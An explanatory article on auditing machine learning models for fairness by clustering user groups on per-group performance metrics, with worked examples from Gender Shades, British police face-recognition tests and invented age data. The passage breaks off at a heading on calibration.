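# Clustering user groups by model performance to find whom a machine learning model serves poorly before launch

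## What does it mean for a model to serve a group poorly, and why cluster the groups?

Clustering user groups by model performance is a way to find out which people a machine learning model will serve badly before it goes into use. A machine learning model is a program that learns from past examples to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a patient will return to hospital or whose face is in a photograph. Developers often judge a model by its average performance on a set of test cases. The clustering method uses the same test cases but measures performance separately for each group of users, then merges groups with similar results. This leaves a few large segments, and the model does worse in some of them than in others. Sepehri and DiCiccio (2020) proposed the method at LinkedIn in *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation*.

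A user group here means people who share one or more recorded attributes, for example women, or people aged 30 to 34 in Brazil. The analyst fixes the groups before looking at any results. Some attributes, such as ethnicity, sex and disability, are protected by discrimination law. Others, such as the type of phone a person uses, are not, but can still be correlated with poor results.

A model can fail a group in more than one way. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) distinguish quality-of-service harms from allocative harms. A model causes a quality-of-service harm when it works less well for one group, as when a speech recogniser gets more of their words wrong. It causes an allocative harm when it steers something scarce, such as a place in a care programme, away from people in one group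 who need it as much as anyone else.

### An average and its parts

Suppose a model has 10,000 users, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and it gives a wrong answer to 4% of group A and 24% of group B. That makes 360 errors in group A and 240 in group B, for an overall error rate of 6%. A developer who sees only the 6% has no reason to suspect that people in group B get wrong answers six times as often as people in group A, or that they make up a tenth of the users but receive 40% of the errors. The overall rate is the sum of the group rates, each weighted by the group's share of users, so the smaller a group is, the less its error rate affects the overall rate. If group B had only 100 people, the overall rate would be 4.2%.

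The obvious remedy is to report performance for each group separately, which Herlihy and colleagues, following Barocas and colleagues, call disaggregated evaluation. Each figure reported is a per-group metric. Their running example is a model that scores diabetes patients by their risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. Patients above a certain score enter a care programme. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 return within 30 days. The model selects 150 patients from the group, including 110 of the 200 who return.

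| Per-group metric | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of all cases that the model gets wrong | (40 + 90) / 1,000 = 13% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who did not return whom the model selected anyway | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | Share of those who did return whom the model missed | 90 / 200 = 45% |
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the model selected | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |

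The model missed nearly half of the patients who needed the programme, although its error rate was only 13%. The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of two groups. In a second group of 1,000 patients, of whom only 50 return, a model that selects nobody has a lower error rate, 5%, but a false negative rate of 100%.

All these figures come from samples, and a different sample would have given slightly different ones. The standard error of a measured rate is its typical distance from the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points if it comes from 100 people and 0.3 points if it comes from 10,000.

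To judge whether two groups really differ, analysts usually compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the true rates were equal. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports p-values from a test of the software with which British police compare an unknown face with photographs of people taken into custody. A false positive is a search that returns a candidate although the person is not in the database. At one setting, 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false positive (standard error 2.6 points), against 0.4% for Black men (standard error 0.3 points). The p-value was below 0.001, so chance is a very poor explanation. For Asian women and men the rates were 3.0% and 5.3%, and the p-value was 0.339. If the two true rates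 were the same, about a third of samples like these would show a gap at least that wide. The laboratory used the conventional cut-off of 0.05 and so did not count this gap as significant, but that does not show that the two rates are equal.

### Gender Shades

The best-known case of a gap behind a good average concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products of this kind on a new set of photographs, labelled by gender and skin type. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Overall the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. For darker-skinned women accuracy fell as low as 65%, while for lighter-skinned men it was close to 100%. These are the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured:

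| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
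| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more attributes. An auditor who checked gender and skin type separately would have found that IBM's product was wrong for 20% of women and 22% of people with darker skin. Both rates are bad, but they are well below the 35% for darker-skinned women. This group made up about a fifth of the photographs and between 61% and 72% of the errors.

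The average also depends heavily on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a face benchmark that the US government released in 2015, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Weighting IBM's error rates for the four combinations of skin tone and gender by each group's share of IJB-A gives an average of about 5% instead of 12%.

Photograph quality could also have explained the pattern, since the European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, whose photographs had consistent lighting and poses and whose skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women.

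*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points in the products of the three companies that the first audit had named. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, showed the old pattern, with error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. Demographic gaps also persist in the latest US government tests of a related task, matching one face to another, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

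### Before launch and after it

Companies that run internet services normally evaluate a new model twice. Before launch, they run it on stored data for which they already know the right answers and compute metrics like those above. If the results are good enough, they run an A/B test, an experiment that gives the new version to a random part of the users and compares them with the rest. The A/B test shows how people respond, which stored data cannot show. In one LinkedIn experiment that Sepehri and DiCiccio describe, the company tried two ways of welcoming new members and counted how many visited the site after opening an email.

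Sepehri and DiCiccio intend their method for both stages, and the arithmetic is much the same. In an A/B test, however, any group for whom the new version is worse has to use it until the experiment ends. An evaluation on stored data avoids this, but it can't detect problems for groups missing from the data.

Such an evaluation can also come after launch. British police had been searching custody photographs by face since 2013 and were running about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test, so the gap between Black women and Black men came to light only after the system was in use. The Home Office commissioned a test of the replacement system before putting it into use. The laboratory found settings at which the new software is highly accurate with no significant variation between demographic groups. These findings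 will inform how the police set up the software, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that second test.

### From a thousand groups to a few

With two attributes of two values each, as in *Gender Shades*, a person can read the results for every group in one table. Real services record far more attributes and values. Two genders, six ethnic categories, nine age bands and ten countries already make 2 × 6 × 9 × 10 = 1,080 groups. Sepehri and DiCiccio note that gender, race, country, device type and patterns of behaviour "easily define over a thousand sub-populations", and Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019), in *FAIRVIS*, expect an auditor to face hundreds or thousands. As the number of groups grows, each group gets smaller. Herlihy and colleagues start from 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women; 620 of the women are over 80, and 6 of those are Hispanic.

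Testing every pair of groups for a difference in model performance produces a long list of results that doesn't sort the groups into segments. *K* groups form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,080 groups form 582,660. Even if the model served all the groups equally well, a significance cut-off of 0.05 would flag about 29,000 pairs as different. A stricter cut-off reduces these false alarms but doesn't shorten the list. The results can also be hard to turn into segments. Group A may be indistinguishable from group B, and B from C, while A and C clearly differ, in which case the results don't determine whether B belongs with A or C. Sepehri and DiCiccio write that such a list would be "difficult to digest and hardly actionable".

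Their alternative is to let an algorithm put the groups together into clusters, so that groups in the same cluster have similar results and different clusters have different ones. They illustrate the idea with age. A service records its members' ages in five-year bands, and its model works well for young members, less well for middle-aged ones and poorly for old ones. The analyst does not know this and sees only the bands. With invented numbers and 1,000 members in each band, the error rates might look like this:

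| Age band | Error rate | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5.1% | Well served, about 5% |
| 25–29 | 4.8% | Well served, about 5% |
| 30–34 | 5.3% | Well served, about 5% |
| 35–39 | 4.9% | Well served, about 5% |
| 40–44 | 8.2% | Less well served, about 8% |
| 45–49 | 7.7% | Less well served, about 8% |
| 50–54 | 8.1% | Less well served, about 8% |
| 55–59 | 14.6% | Poorly served, about 15% |
| 60–64 | 15.3% | Poorly served, about 15% |
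| 65–69 | 14.9% | Poorly served, about 15% |

Clustering reduces ten age bands, which would have needed 45 pairwise comparisons, to three ranges that are easy to understand. It hides the small differences within each range, which could easily be due to chance. It also makes the estimates more precise. A 5% error rate has a standard error of 0.7 points in a single band and half that in the four youngest bands combined.

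The clusters in this example are unbroken age ranges only because the model gets steadily worse as people get older. The algorithm groups age bands by how well the model performs on them, whether or not the bands are adjacent. If the model had done equally badly for people in their early twenties and late sixties, the algorithm would have put those two bands in the same cluster. Members of a cluster may therefore have little in common besides how well the model performs for them.

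Analysts already do something like this clustering by hand when there are few groups. In the police test, the National Physical Laboratory found false positive rates of 3.3%, 5.2% and 2.2% for three age bands between 12 and 41, with no significant differences among them, and 0.1% for people aged 42 and over. It then merged the three younger bands and compared everyone under 42 with everyone older, which gave a p-value below 0.001. Nobody can do this by eye with a thousand groups, and someone who chooses the merges after seeing the numbers can easily choose the ones that look most striking.

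"Fair clustering" is a different problem. It aims to make the division into clusters itself fair, often by requiring a balanced mix of men and women or of ethnic groups in each cluster. A company might use it when dividing customers into segments for different offers. The method described here uses clusters to inspect another model, so a cluster made up entirely of one ethnic group would be a finding rather than a defect.

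An algorithm can form such clusters by merging groups or by splitting them. Sepehri and DiCiccio's algorithm starts with known groups and repeatedly merges the two most alike until all the remaining groups differ from one another. Bias-aware clustering, or HBAC, starts with all users together and repeatedly splits them by their features, so it can be used when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

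## How does the clustering work, step by step?

Sepehri and DiCiccio's algorithm takes as input the users divided into *K* non-overlapping groups, a metric such as error rate for each group, the standard error of each group's metric, and an error tolerance, α. "Women" and "people in Brazil" overlap, so an analyst interested in both attributes would use combinations such as women in Brazil and men in Brazil.

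At the start, every group is a cluster of its own. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Test every pair of clusters for equality and record the p-values.
2. Find the pair with the largest p-value, which is the pair with the weakest evidence of a difference.
3. If that p-value is below a threshold, stop and report the clusters.
4. Otherwise merge the pair into one cluster and return to step 1.

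If the largest p-value is below the threshold, all the others are too, so the algorithm stops only when every remaining pair of clusters differs significantly at that threshold. If the model serves all the groups about equally well, merging usually continues until one cluster is left, which means the algorithm has found no evidence of unequal performance.

The threshold is stricter than α because a run involves many tests. Sepehri and DiCiccio prove that α/*K* keeps false findings within the tolerance if the p-values are independent of earlier merges. They suggest α/*K*² when every round uses the same data. With six groups and α = 0.05, α/*K*² is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014.

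Merging also helps when pairwise tests can't distinguish a group from either of two groups that clearly differ from each other, because it decides where that group goes. Take three groups of 2,000 people each, with error rates of 10%, 12% and 14.4%, and a p-value threshold of 0.05/9, about 0.0056. The p-value is 0.043 for the 10% and 12% groups, 0.025 for the 12% and 14.4% groups, and 0.00002 for the 10% and 14.4% groups, so only the last pair counts as different. Sitko and Biecek (2017) give this kind of inconsistency as a reason for merging groups one pair at a time in *The Merging Path Plot*. The algorithm first merges the 10% and 12% groups, because they have the largest p-value. It then compares the merged group, with an error rate of about 10.9%, with the 14.4% group. The p-value is now 0.0002, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops with two clusters.

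Every group now belongs to exactly one cluster, but the 12% group's placement was close. The evidence separating it from the 14.4% group was only slightly stronger than the evidence separating it from the 10% group, and a slightly different sample could have reversed the placement. The algorithm can't revise this placement later because it is greedy, meaning that it makes the best merge available at each step and never undoes one, as Murtagh and Contreras (2011) explain in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*. A greedy algorithm is used because it is fast. There are 203 ways to divide six groups into clusters and 115,975 ways to divide ten, so comparing every possible division soon becomes impractical.

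Merging groups by statistical significance is much older than its use on machine learning models. Sitko and Biecek trace it to the statistician John Tukey, who in 1949 proposed an iterative procedure for merging groups with similar averages. A closer precedent is CHAID, a method for building decision trees that Kass published in 1980. Survey statisticians still use it to adjust for people who don't respond, according to *sCHAID* (Opsomer and Riddles, 2025). Before CHAID splits the data by an attribute such as region, it joins the two categories with the least significant difference, and repeats this until all the remaining categories differ at a chosen level, according to IBM's *CHAID node* documentation. Sepehri and DiCiccio use nearly the same loop, but add a guarantee about the final set of clusters, a fast way of updating the tests, and the application to fairness.

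### The test for one pair

Suppose two groups have measured rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. The test statistic is

(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²).

The statistic divides the squared gap between the two rates by the squared standard error of that gap, so it compares the gap with what chance alone would typically produce. A value near 1 is unremarkable, but a value of 16 means the gap is four times its standard error.

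Sepehri and DiCiccio derive the formula from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit if each group has its own true rate with how well they fit if both groups have the same rate. Separate rates can match *m*₁ and *m*₂ exactly, so only the common rate leaves a misfit. The best-fitting common rate is the average of *m*₁ and *m*₂, each weighted by 1/SE². The misfit is the squared distance of each measured rate from this average, divided by that rate's squared standard error and summed over the two groups. This sum simplifies to the formula above.

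If the true rates are equal and the samples are reasonably large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. The p-value is the share of that distribution above the measured value. A statistic of 3.84 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and 10.22 corresponds to 0.05/36. A larger statistic always means a smaller p-value, so the pair with the largest p-value is also the pair with the smallest statistic.

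Sepehri and DiCiccio wrote the formula for A/B tests, where *m* is the percentage change in a business metric within one country. They point out that it also applies to error rates and most other measures of a classifier's quality, since these too are built from sums over many cases. The formula fails for a group in which the model made no errors, because the group's measured standard error is zero and it would receive infinite weight. In *Gender Shades*, for example, Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men. An analyst needs a different estimate of the standard error for such a group.

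### What a merge changes

After a merge, the algorithm needs a rate and a standard error for the new cluster. It could return to the individual users and compute both again, but two running sums make this unnecessary. For each cluster the algorithm stores

- *S*, the sum of 1/SE² over the groups in the cluster;
- *T*, the sum of *m*/SE² over the same groups.

The cluster's rate is *T*/*S*, an average that gives more weight to precisely measured groups, and its squared standard error is 1/*S*. To merge two clusters, the algorithm adds their *S* values together and their *T* values together. The formula for a pair of groups then works unchanged for a pair of clusters, however many groups each contains.

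This arithmetic relies on a property that Sepehri and DiCiccio call merge-invariance. A notion of similarity is merge-invariant if, whenever three groups are similar to one another, each is also similar to the other two combined. Equal error rates have this property, because combining two groups that each have a true error rate of 8% gives a larger group with the same rate.

### Six age groups

This example uses invented results for a model with 14,060 users in six age groups. The model is wrong for 10.0% of users overall. Rates and standard errors are in percentage points.

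| Age group | People | Error rate | Standard error | *S* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 4,000 | 8.0 | 0.43 | 5.43 | 43.48 |
| 30–39 | 4,000 | 8.4 | 0.44 | 5.20 | 43.67 |
| 40–49 | 3,000 | 11.0 | 0.57 | 3.06 | 33.71 |
| 50–59 | 2,000 | 11.6 | 0.72 | 1.95 | 22.62 |
| 60–69 | 1,000 | 18.0 | 1.21 | 0.68 | 12.20 |
| 70+ | 60 | 25.0 | 5.59 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Six groups form 15 pairs. For the two youngest groups, the squared standard errors are 0.184 and 0.192, so the statistic is 0.4² / (0.184 + 0.192) = 0.425. These are the statistics for all the pairs:

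| | 30–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.425 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 60.2 | 9.2 |
| 30–39 | | 13.0 | 14.5 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| 40–49 | | | 0.429 | 27.2 | 6.2 |
| 50–59 | | | | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| 60–69 | | | | | 1.5 |

With α = 0.05 and a p-value threshold of 0.05/36, a pair counts as different if its statistic exceeds 10.22. Eight of the 15 pairs meet this condition. The two youngest groups have the smallest statistic, by a narrow margin, so they merge first. Their sums become *S* = 5.43 + 5.20 = 10.63 and *T* = 43.48 + 43.67 = 87.15, which gives a rate of 87.15/10.63 = 8.2%. The standard error falls to 1/√10.63 = 0.31 points.

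The algorithm now has five clusters. It tests the new one against the other four and keeps the remaining results from the first round. The run continues as follows:

| Round | Clusters | Most similar pair | Statistic | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20–29 and 30–39 | 0.425 | 0.514 | Merge, at 8.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 40–49 and 50–59 | 0.429 | 0.512 | Merge, at 11.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 60–69 and 70+ | 1.50 | 0.221 | Merge, at 18.3% |
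| 4 | 3 | 40–59 and 60+ | 31.2 | 0.00000002 | Stop |

In the fourth round even the most similar pair has a p-value far below 0.0014. The final clusters are:

| Cluster | People | Error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 8,000 | 8.2% | 0.31 points |
| 40–59 | 5,000 | 11.2% | 0.45 points |
| 60+ | 1,060 | 18.3% | 1.19 points |

The algorithm gives the oldest cluster an error rate of 18.3%, slightly below the 18.4% from a simple count. The model made 180 errors among people in their sixties and 15 among people of 70 and over, for a total of 195 errors among 1,060 people. The two rates differ because the algorithm weights each group by how precisely its error rate is measured. With the same number of people, an error rate of 25% is measured less precisely than one of 18%, so each person in the 70+ group counts for a little less.

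The three clusters preserve nearly all the measurable variation between the age groups. If the algorithm had continued merging to a single cluster, the last two merges would have had statistics of 31.2 and 57.1, and all five statistics would have added up to 90.6. This total equals the statistic for a single test of whether all six groups have the same rate. The three merges the algorithm made account for only 2.4 of it, or less than 3%.

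A single test on all six groups would also have very clearly detected a difference, but the clusters show which groups differ. Traditional tests of this kind, such as the chi-square test and the analysis of variance, can establish only that the groups are not all alike, as Sepehri and DiCiccio note.

### The cost of a run

Sepehri and DiCiccio give the computational complexity of their method as O(*n* + *K*²), where *n* is the number of users. This notation describes how the work grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. The *n* term comes from one pass through the data to compute each group's rate and standard error. The algorithm doesn't use individual users' data after that pass, so the remaining work depends only on *K*.

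Sepehri and DiCiccio say that most other methods need time at least quadratic in the number of users, while some iterative ones need O(*K*²*n* + *K*³) for each iteration. With ten million users and 1,080 groups, *n* + *K*² is about 11 million and *K*²*n* + *K*³ is about 12 trillion. The gap would matter to a company with a very large membership, although these figures are not running times.

The algorithm saves computation in the *K*² part by keeping old results, since a merge affects only the pairs that involve the two merged clusters. In the six-group example, it computed 15 statistics in the first round and then 4, 3 and 2 new ones, for a total of 24. Recomputing every statistic in each round would have meant computing 34. The difference grows quickly with the number of groups. Merging 1,080 groups into one cluster requires computing about 1.2 million statistics if the algorithm keeps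 its results and about 210 million if it starts afresh each round.

Finding the smallest statistic in each round also takes time. Scanning every pair each round would bring the total back to O(*K*³), the figure that *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Family* (2015) gives for a naive version of this kind of clustering. A priority queue, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item, lowers it to O(*K*² log *K*). Sepehri and DiCiccio's listing doesn't specify a search method, and reaching their O(*K*²) requires a faster one than either of these.

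The method is closely related to a standard one, Ward's method (also called the minimum variance method), which merges at each step the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. If each group has a weight of 1/SE², Ward's criterion is exactly Sepehri and DiCiccio's statistic. Murtagh and Contreras describe how to run Ward's method in O(*K*²) time. The procedure starts from any cluster, moves to its nearest neighbour, then to that neighbour's nearest neighbour, and so on until it finds two clusters that are each other's nearest. It can merge these two immediately without changing the final tree of merges.

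This works because merging two clusters in Ward's method never produces a cluster that is closer to a third cluster than the two were to each other. The statistics of successive merges therefore never fall, as in the sequence 0.425, 0.429, 1.50, 31.2, 57.1. The algorithm can safely stop the first time the most similar pair differs, because no later merge would have weaker evidence against it.

With a single metric, the most similar pair can be found even faster by sorting the clusters from lowest rate to highest, because that pair is always adjacent. To see why, suppose that cluster B lies between A and C, and that the statistics for A and B and for B and C are both at least *c*. The gap from A to B is then at least √*c* × SE of A, and the gap from B to C is at least √*c* × SE of C. Adding the two gaps and squaring the sum shows that the statistic for A and C is larger than *c*, so A and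 C cannot be the most similar pair.

An analyst can therefore test only neighbours, which takes about 3,200 tests for 1,080 groups instead of more than a million. For the statistic used here, this gives exactly the same clusters as testing every pair. Sitko and Biecek offer a neighbours-only option in their software, reasoning that groups with close averages are more likely to merge.

### An error tolerance instead of a number of clusters

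Many familiar clustering methods require the user to choose the number of clusters, *k*. The k-means algorithm places *k* centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. A Gaussian mixture models the data as a blend of *k* bell curves and estimates the position, width and size of each. In FAIRVIS, a tool for auditing models that clusters individual cases by their features, Cabrera and colleagues let the user adjust the number of clusters and found this flexibility helpful for exploring data. Increasing the number makes the groups smaller and more tightly defined.

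Someone evaluating a model before launch usually has no basis for choosing the number of clusters, because the evaluation itself should help discover how many levels of service the model provides. Some rules choose the number automatically, but Sepehri and DiCiccio consider them unsatisfying for this problem. They also object that k-means and Gaussian mixtures do not start from existing groups of users.

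An analyst could still apply k-means to the six error rates in the example. With three clusters, the best solution puts everyone under 60 in one cluster, people in their sixties in another, and the 60 people aged 70 and over in a third. Ordinary k-means uses only the six rates, two of which are far from the rest, and ignores that one rate comes from 60 people and another from 4,000. It therefore merges people under 40 with those aged 40 to 59, whose error rates differ by more than chance could explain, while separating people in their sixties from those aged 70 and over, whose difference could be due to chance.

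In Sepehri and DiCiccio's method, the analyst chooses α, the level of error they will tolerate, based on their knowledge of the application. It is usually set to 0.05. A higher α makes the algorithm more likely to declare a difference, so it leaves more clusters, some of which may differ only by chance. A lower α makes it merge more clusters, which is more likely to hide a real difference. An analyst looking for people whom a medical model serves badly might reasonably accept more false alarms than one testing two designs of a welcome email.

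α determines only where the merging stops, not the order of the merges, so an analyst can run the merging to the end once and look at the whole sequence. In the six-group example, the p-value drops from 0.221 to 0.00000002 between the third and fourth rounds, so any α between 0.0001 and 0.5 would have given the same three clusters. If the p-values had declined gradually, the number of clusters would have depended much more on the choice of α.

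Sitko and Biecek's data on happiness in Europe show how large that dependence can be. The data cover 21 countries and about 200,000 survey answers, which the software divides into happy and not happy. Sitko and Biecek choose the number of clusters with a criterion that adds a fixed penalty for each cluster. A merge improves the criterion when its statistic is smaller than the penalty, so the penalty works like the cut-off of 10.22 in the age example. A penalty of 2 left 17 clusters of countries, a penalty of 12.2 left nine, and a penalty of 500 left four. For 21 countries and α = 0.05, Sepehri and DiCiccio's threshold corresponds to a cut-off of about 14.9, not far above the 12.2 that left nine clusters.

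Sitko and Biecek suggest the much larger penalty because the sample is so large. With enough data, a significance test detects differences too small to matter. If each age group in the example had 100 times as many people and the same error rate, every statistic would be 100 times larger. The most similar pair, with error rates of 8.0% and 8.4%, would have a statistic of 42.5, so the algorithm would stop in the first round and return all six groups unmerged, even though the model would be no less fair than before. The number of clusters thus depends on the amount of data as well as on the model. α controls the risk of mistaking chance for a difference, but it doesn't specify how big a difference has to be to matter.

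### Reading the clusters

The algorithm only merges neighbours in the ranking by error rate, so each cluster is an unbroken run of groups in that ranking. Groups in the same cluster perform similarly, but this is not evidence that they do so for the same reason. When Sitko and Biecek clustered 43 countries by the mathematics scores of their 15-year-olds, Poland ended up with Canada, Chile with Malaysia, and Montenegro with Uruguay.

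An analyst who wants every cluster to be an unbroken age range can use a rule from CHAID, which merges ordered categories such as age bands only if they are adjacent. But two distant age groups with the same high error rate would then appear as two clusters, each with less data.

The evidence that clusters differ is also much stronger than the evidence that groups within a cluster are alike. Two clusters stay separate because the data would be very surprising if their true rates were equal, whereas groups share a cluster only because the data did not rule out equality. A large p-value means only that the data are not unusual if the rates are equal, and they may be no more unusual under many other assumptions, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

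The two oldest groups in the example illustrate this. The p-value for equal error rates was 0.22. The measured gap was 7 points, so by symmetry a true gap of 14 points would also have a p-value of 0.22. The data fit a 14-point gap as well as they fit no gap, and they fit a 7-point gap best. The 70+ group is so small that, at this threshold, the test in the first round could not separate it from any of the other five groups, including the one with an error rate of 8%. The algorithm placed it with people in their sixties because their error rate was the closest.

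To claim that two groups are served about equally well, an analyst needs an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend this test for any study meant to show that there is no meaningful difference. The analyst sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. An easy way is to compute a 90% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, and check that all of it lies within the margin.

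Suppose the developers decide that a gap of less than 2 points doesn't matter. The three pairs that the algorithm merged then compare as follows:

| Merged groups | Measured gap | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 and 30–39 | 0.4 points | −0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |
| 40–49 and 50–59 | 0.6 points | −0.9 to 2.1 | Not shown |
| 60–69 and 70+ | 7.0 points | −2.4 to 16.4 | Not shown |

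The first two pairs had almost identical p-values in the clustering, 0.514 and 0.512, but only the first passes. The second narrowly fails because its groups are smaller, and it would pass with a somewhat larger sample at the same rates. For the oldest pair, the interval runs from a slightly lower error rate among people over 70 to one 16 points higher, and 60 people are far too few to narrow it.

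## Which measures of performance can the groups be clustered on?

Sepehri and DiCiccio's method accepts any metric that has a test for equality and is merge-invariant, meaning that if three groups have equal values, each also has the same value as the other two combined. The method's statistical guarantee depends on this property. If a model serves all groups equally well, a merge-invariant metric keeps the clusters equal after every merge, so the algorithm can report a difference only by chance, and the threshold keeps that rare. With a metric that lacks the property, merging equal groups can create a difference between clusters.

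### Rates and averages

Groups can be clustered on most common metrics. If two groups have equal error rates, merging them leaves the rate unchanged, because the merged rate is an average of the two, weighted by group size. The same is true of selection rates, and of false positive rates if the weights are the numbers of people whose true answer is "no". Sepehri and DiCiccio point out that the argument also works when rates are similar rather than equal. Suppose two false positive rates are similar if they are within one percentage point of each other. A merged rate lies between the rates of its two parts, so a third group within one point of both parts is also within one point of the merged group.

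*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) shows that two metrics for predicted probabilities also average in this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

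A metric is unsuitable if groups with equal values can combine into a group with a different value. Sepehri and DiCiccio give the variance as an example. Suppose a model predicts delivery times for two equally large groups. Its predictions are on average 5 minutes too early for one group and 5 minutes too late for the other, and the errors have a variance of 4 within each group. The variance in the combined group is 4 + 5² = 29.

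Balanced accuracy fails less obviously. It is the mean of a model's accuracy on true "yes" cases and its accuracy on true "no" cases. Suppose one group has 90 "yes" and 10 "no" cases, and the model gets every "yes" case and 60% of the "no" cases right. Another group has 10 "yes" and 90 "no" cases, and the model gets 60% of the "yes" cases and every "no" case right. Balanced accuracy is 80% in each group but 96% when the groups are combined, because the model is then right on 96 of 100 "yes" cases and 96 of 100 "no" cases.

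| Metric | Merge-invariant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, selection rate | Yes | Average over everyone |
| False positive rate | Yes | Average over true "no" cases |
| False negative rate | Yes | Average over true "yes" cases |
| Precision (share of selected people who are true "yes" cases) | Yes | Average over selected people |
| Brier score, log loss | Yes | Average over everyone |
| Variance of errors | No | Merging adds the gap between the group averages |
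| Balanced accuracy | No | Its two halves have different weights |
| Area under the ROC curve | No | Merging adds comparisons between groups |
| Size of the calibration error | No | Opposite errors cancel |

### Area under the curve

Many models give each person a score, and the cut-off is chosen later. A common measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who returns to hospital, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. Sepehri and DiCiccio list AUC among the metrics on which groups can be compared, but it isn't merge-invariant.

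To see this, take two groups with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In group A every positive case has a score of 0.9 and every negative case 0.6. In group B the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. Within each group the ranking is perfect, so both AUCs are 1. Combining the groups creates four kinds of comparison:

| | Negative from A (0.6) | Negative from B (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive from A (0.9) | Right | Right |
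| Positive from B (0.5) | Wrong | Right |

Three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, so the combined AUC is 0.75. A third group with an AUC of 1 would have the same AUC as A and B separately, but not as the two combined.

Sudjianto and Liu write the overall AUC as

AUC = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* AUC*ᵢⱼ*,

where AUC*ᵢⱼ* is the probability that a positive case from cluster *i* outranks a negative case from cluster *j*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the share of all positive–negative pairs that are of this kind. A group's own AUC covers only the terms with *i* = *j*.

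The fast version of the merging algorithm would not compute the 0.75, because it averages the groups' stored values without using the individual scores. It would report A and B as one cluster with a value of 1. That is a correct average of the AUCs within the groups, and an analyst can legitimately cluster on it, but it isn't the AUC of all the people in the cluster taken together. It also hides the serious problem that, with a single cut-off of 0.55, the model would select everyone in A and nobody in B.

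Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found a milder case of this in data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They trained their own model on records of 6,167 people. Its AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white ones, so on this metric it worked slightly better for Black defendants. But when a white defendant who didn't reoffend was paired with a Black defendant who reoffended violently, the model ranked the white defendant as safer in 81% of pairs. With the races swapped, it ranked the Black defendant as safer in only 60% of pairs. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns for this reason that comparing AUCs across groups can mislead about both a model's quality and its fairness.

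### Calibration

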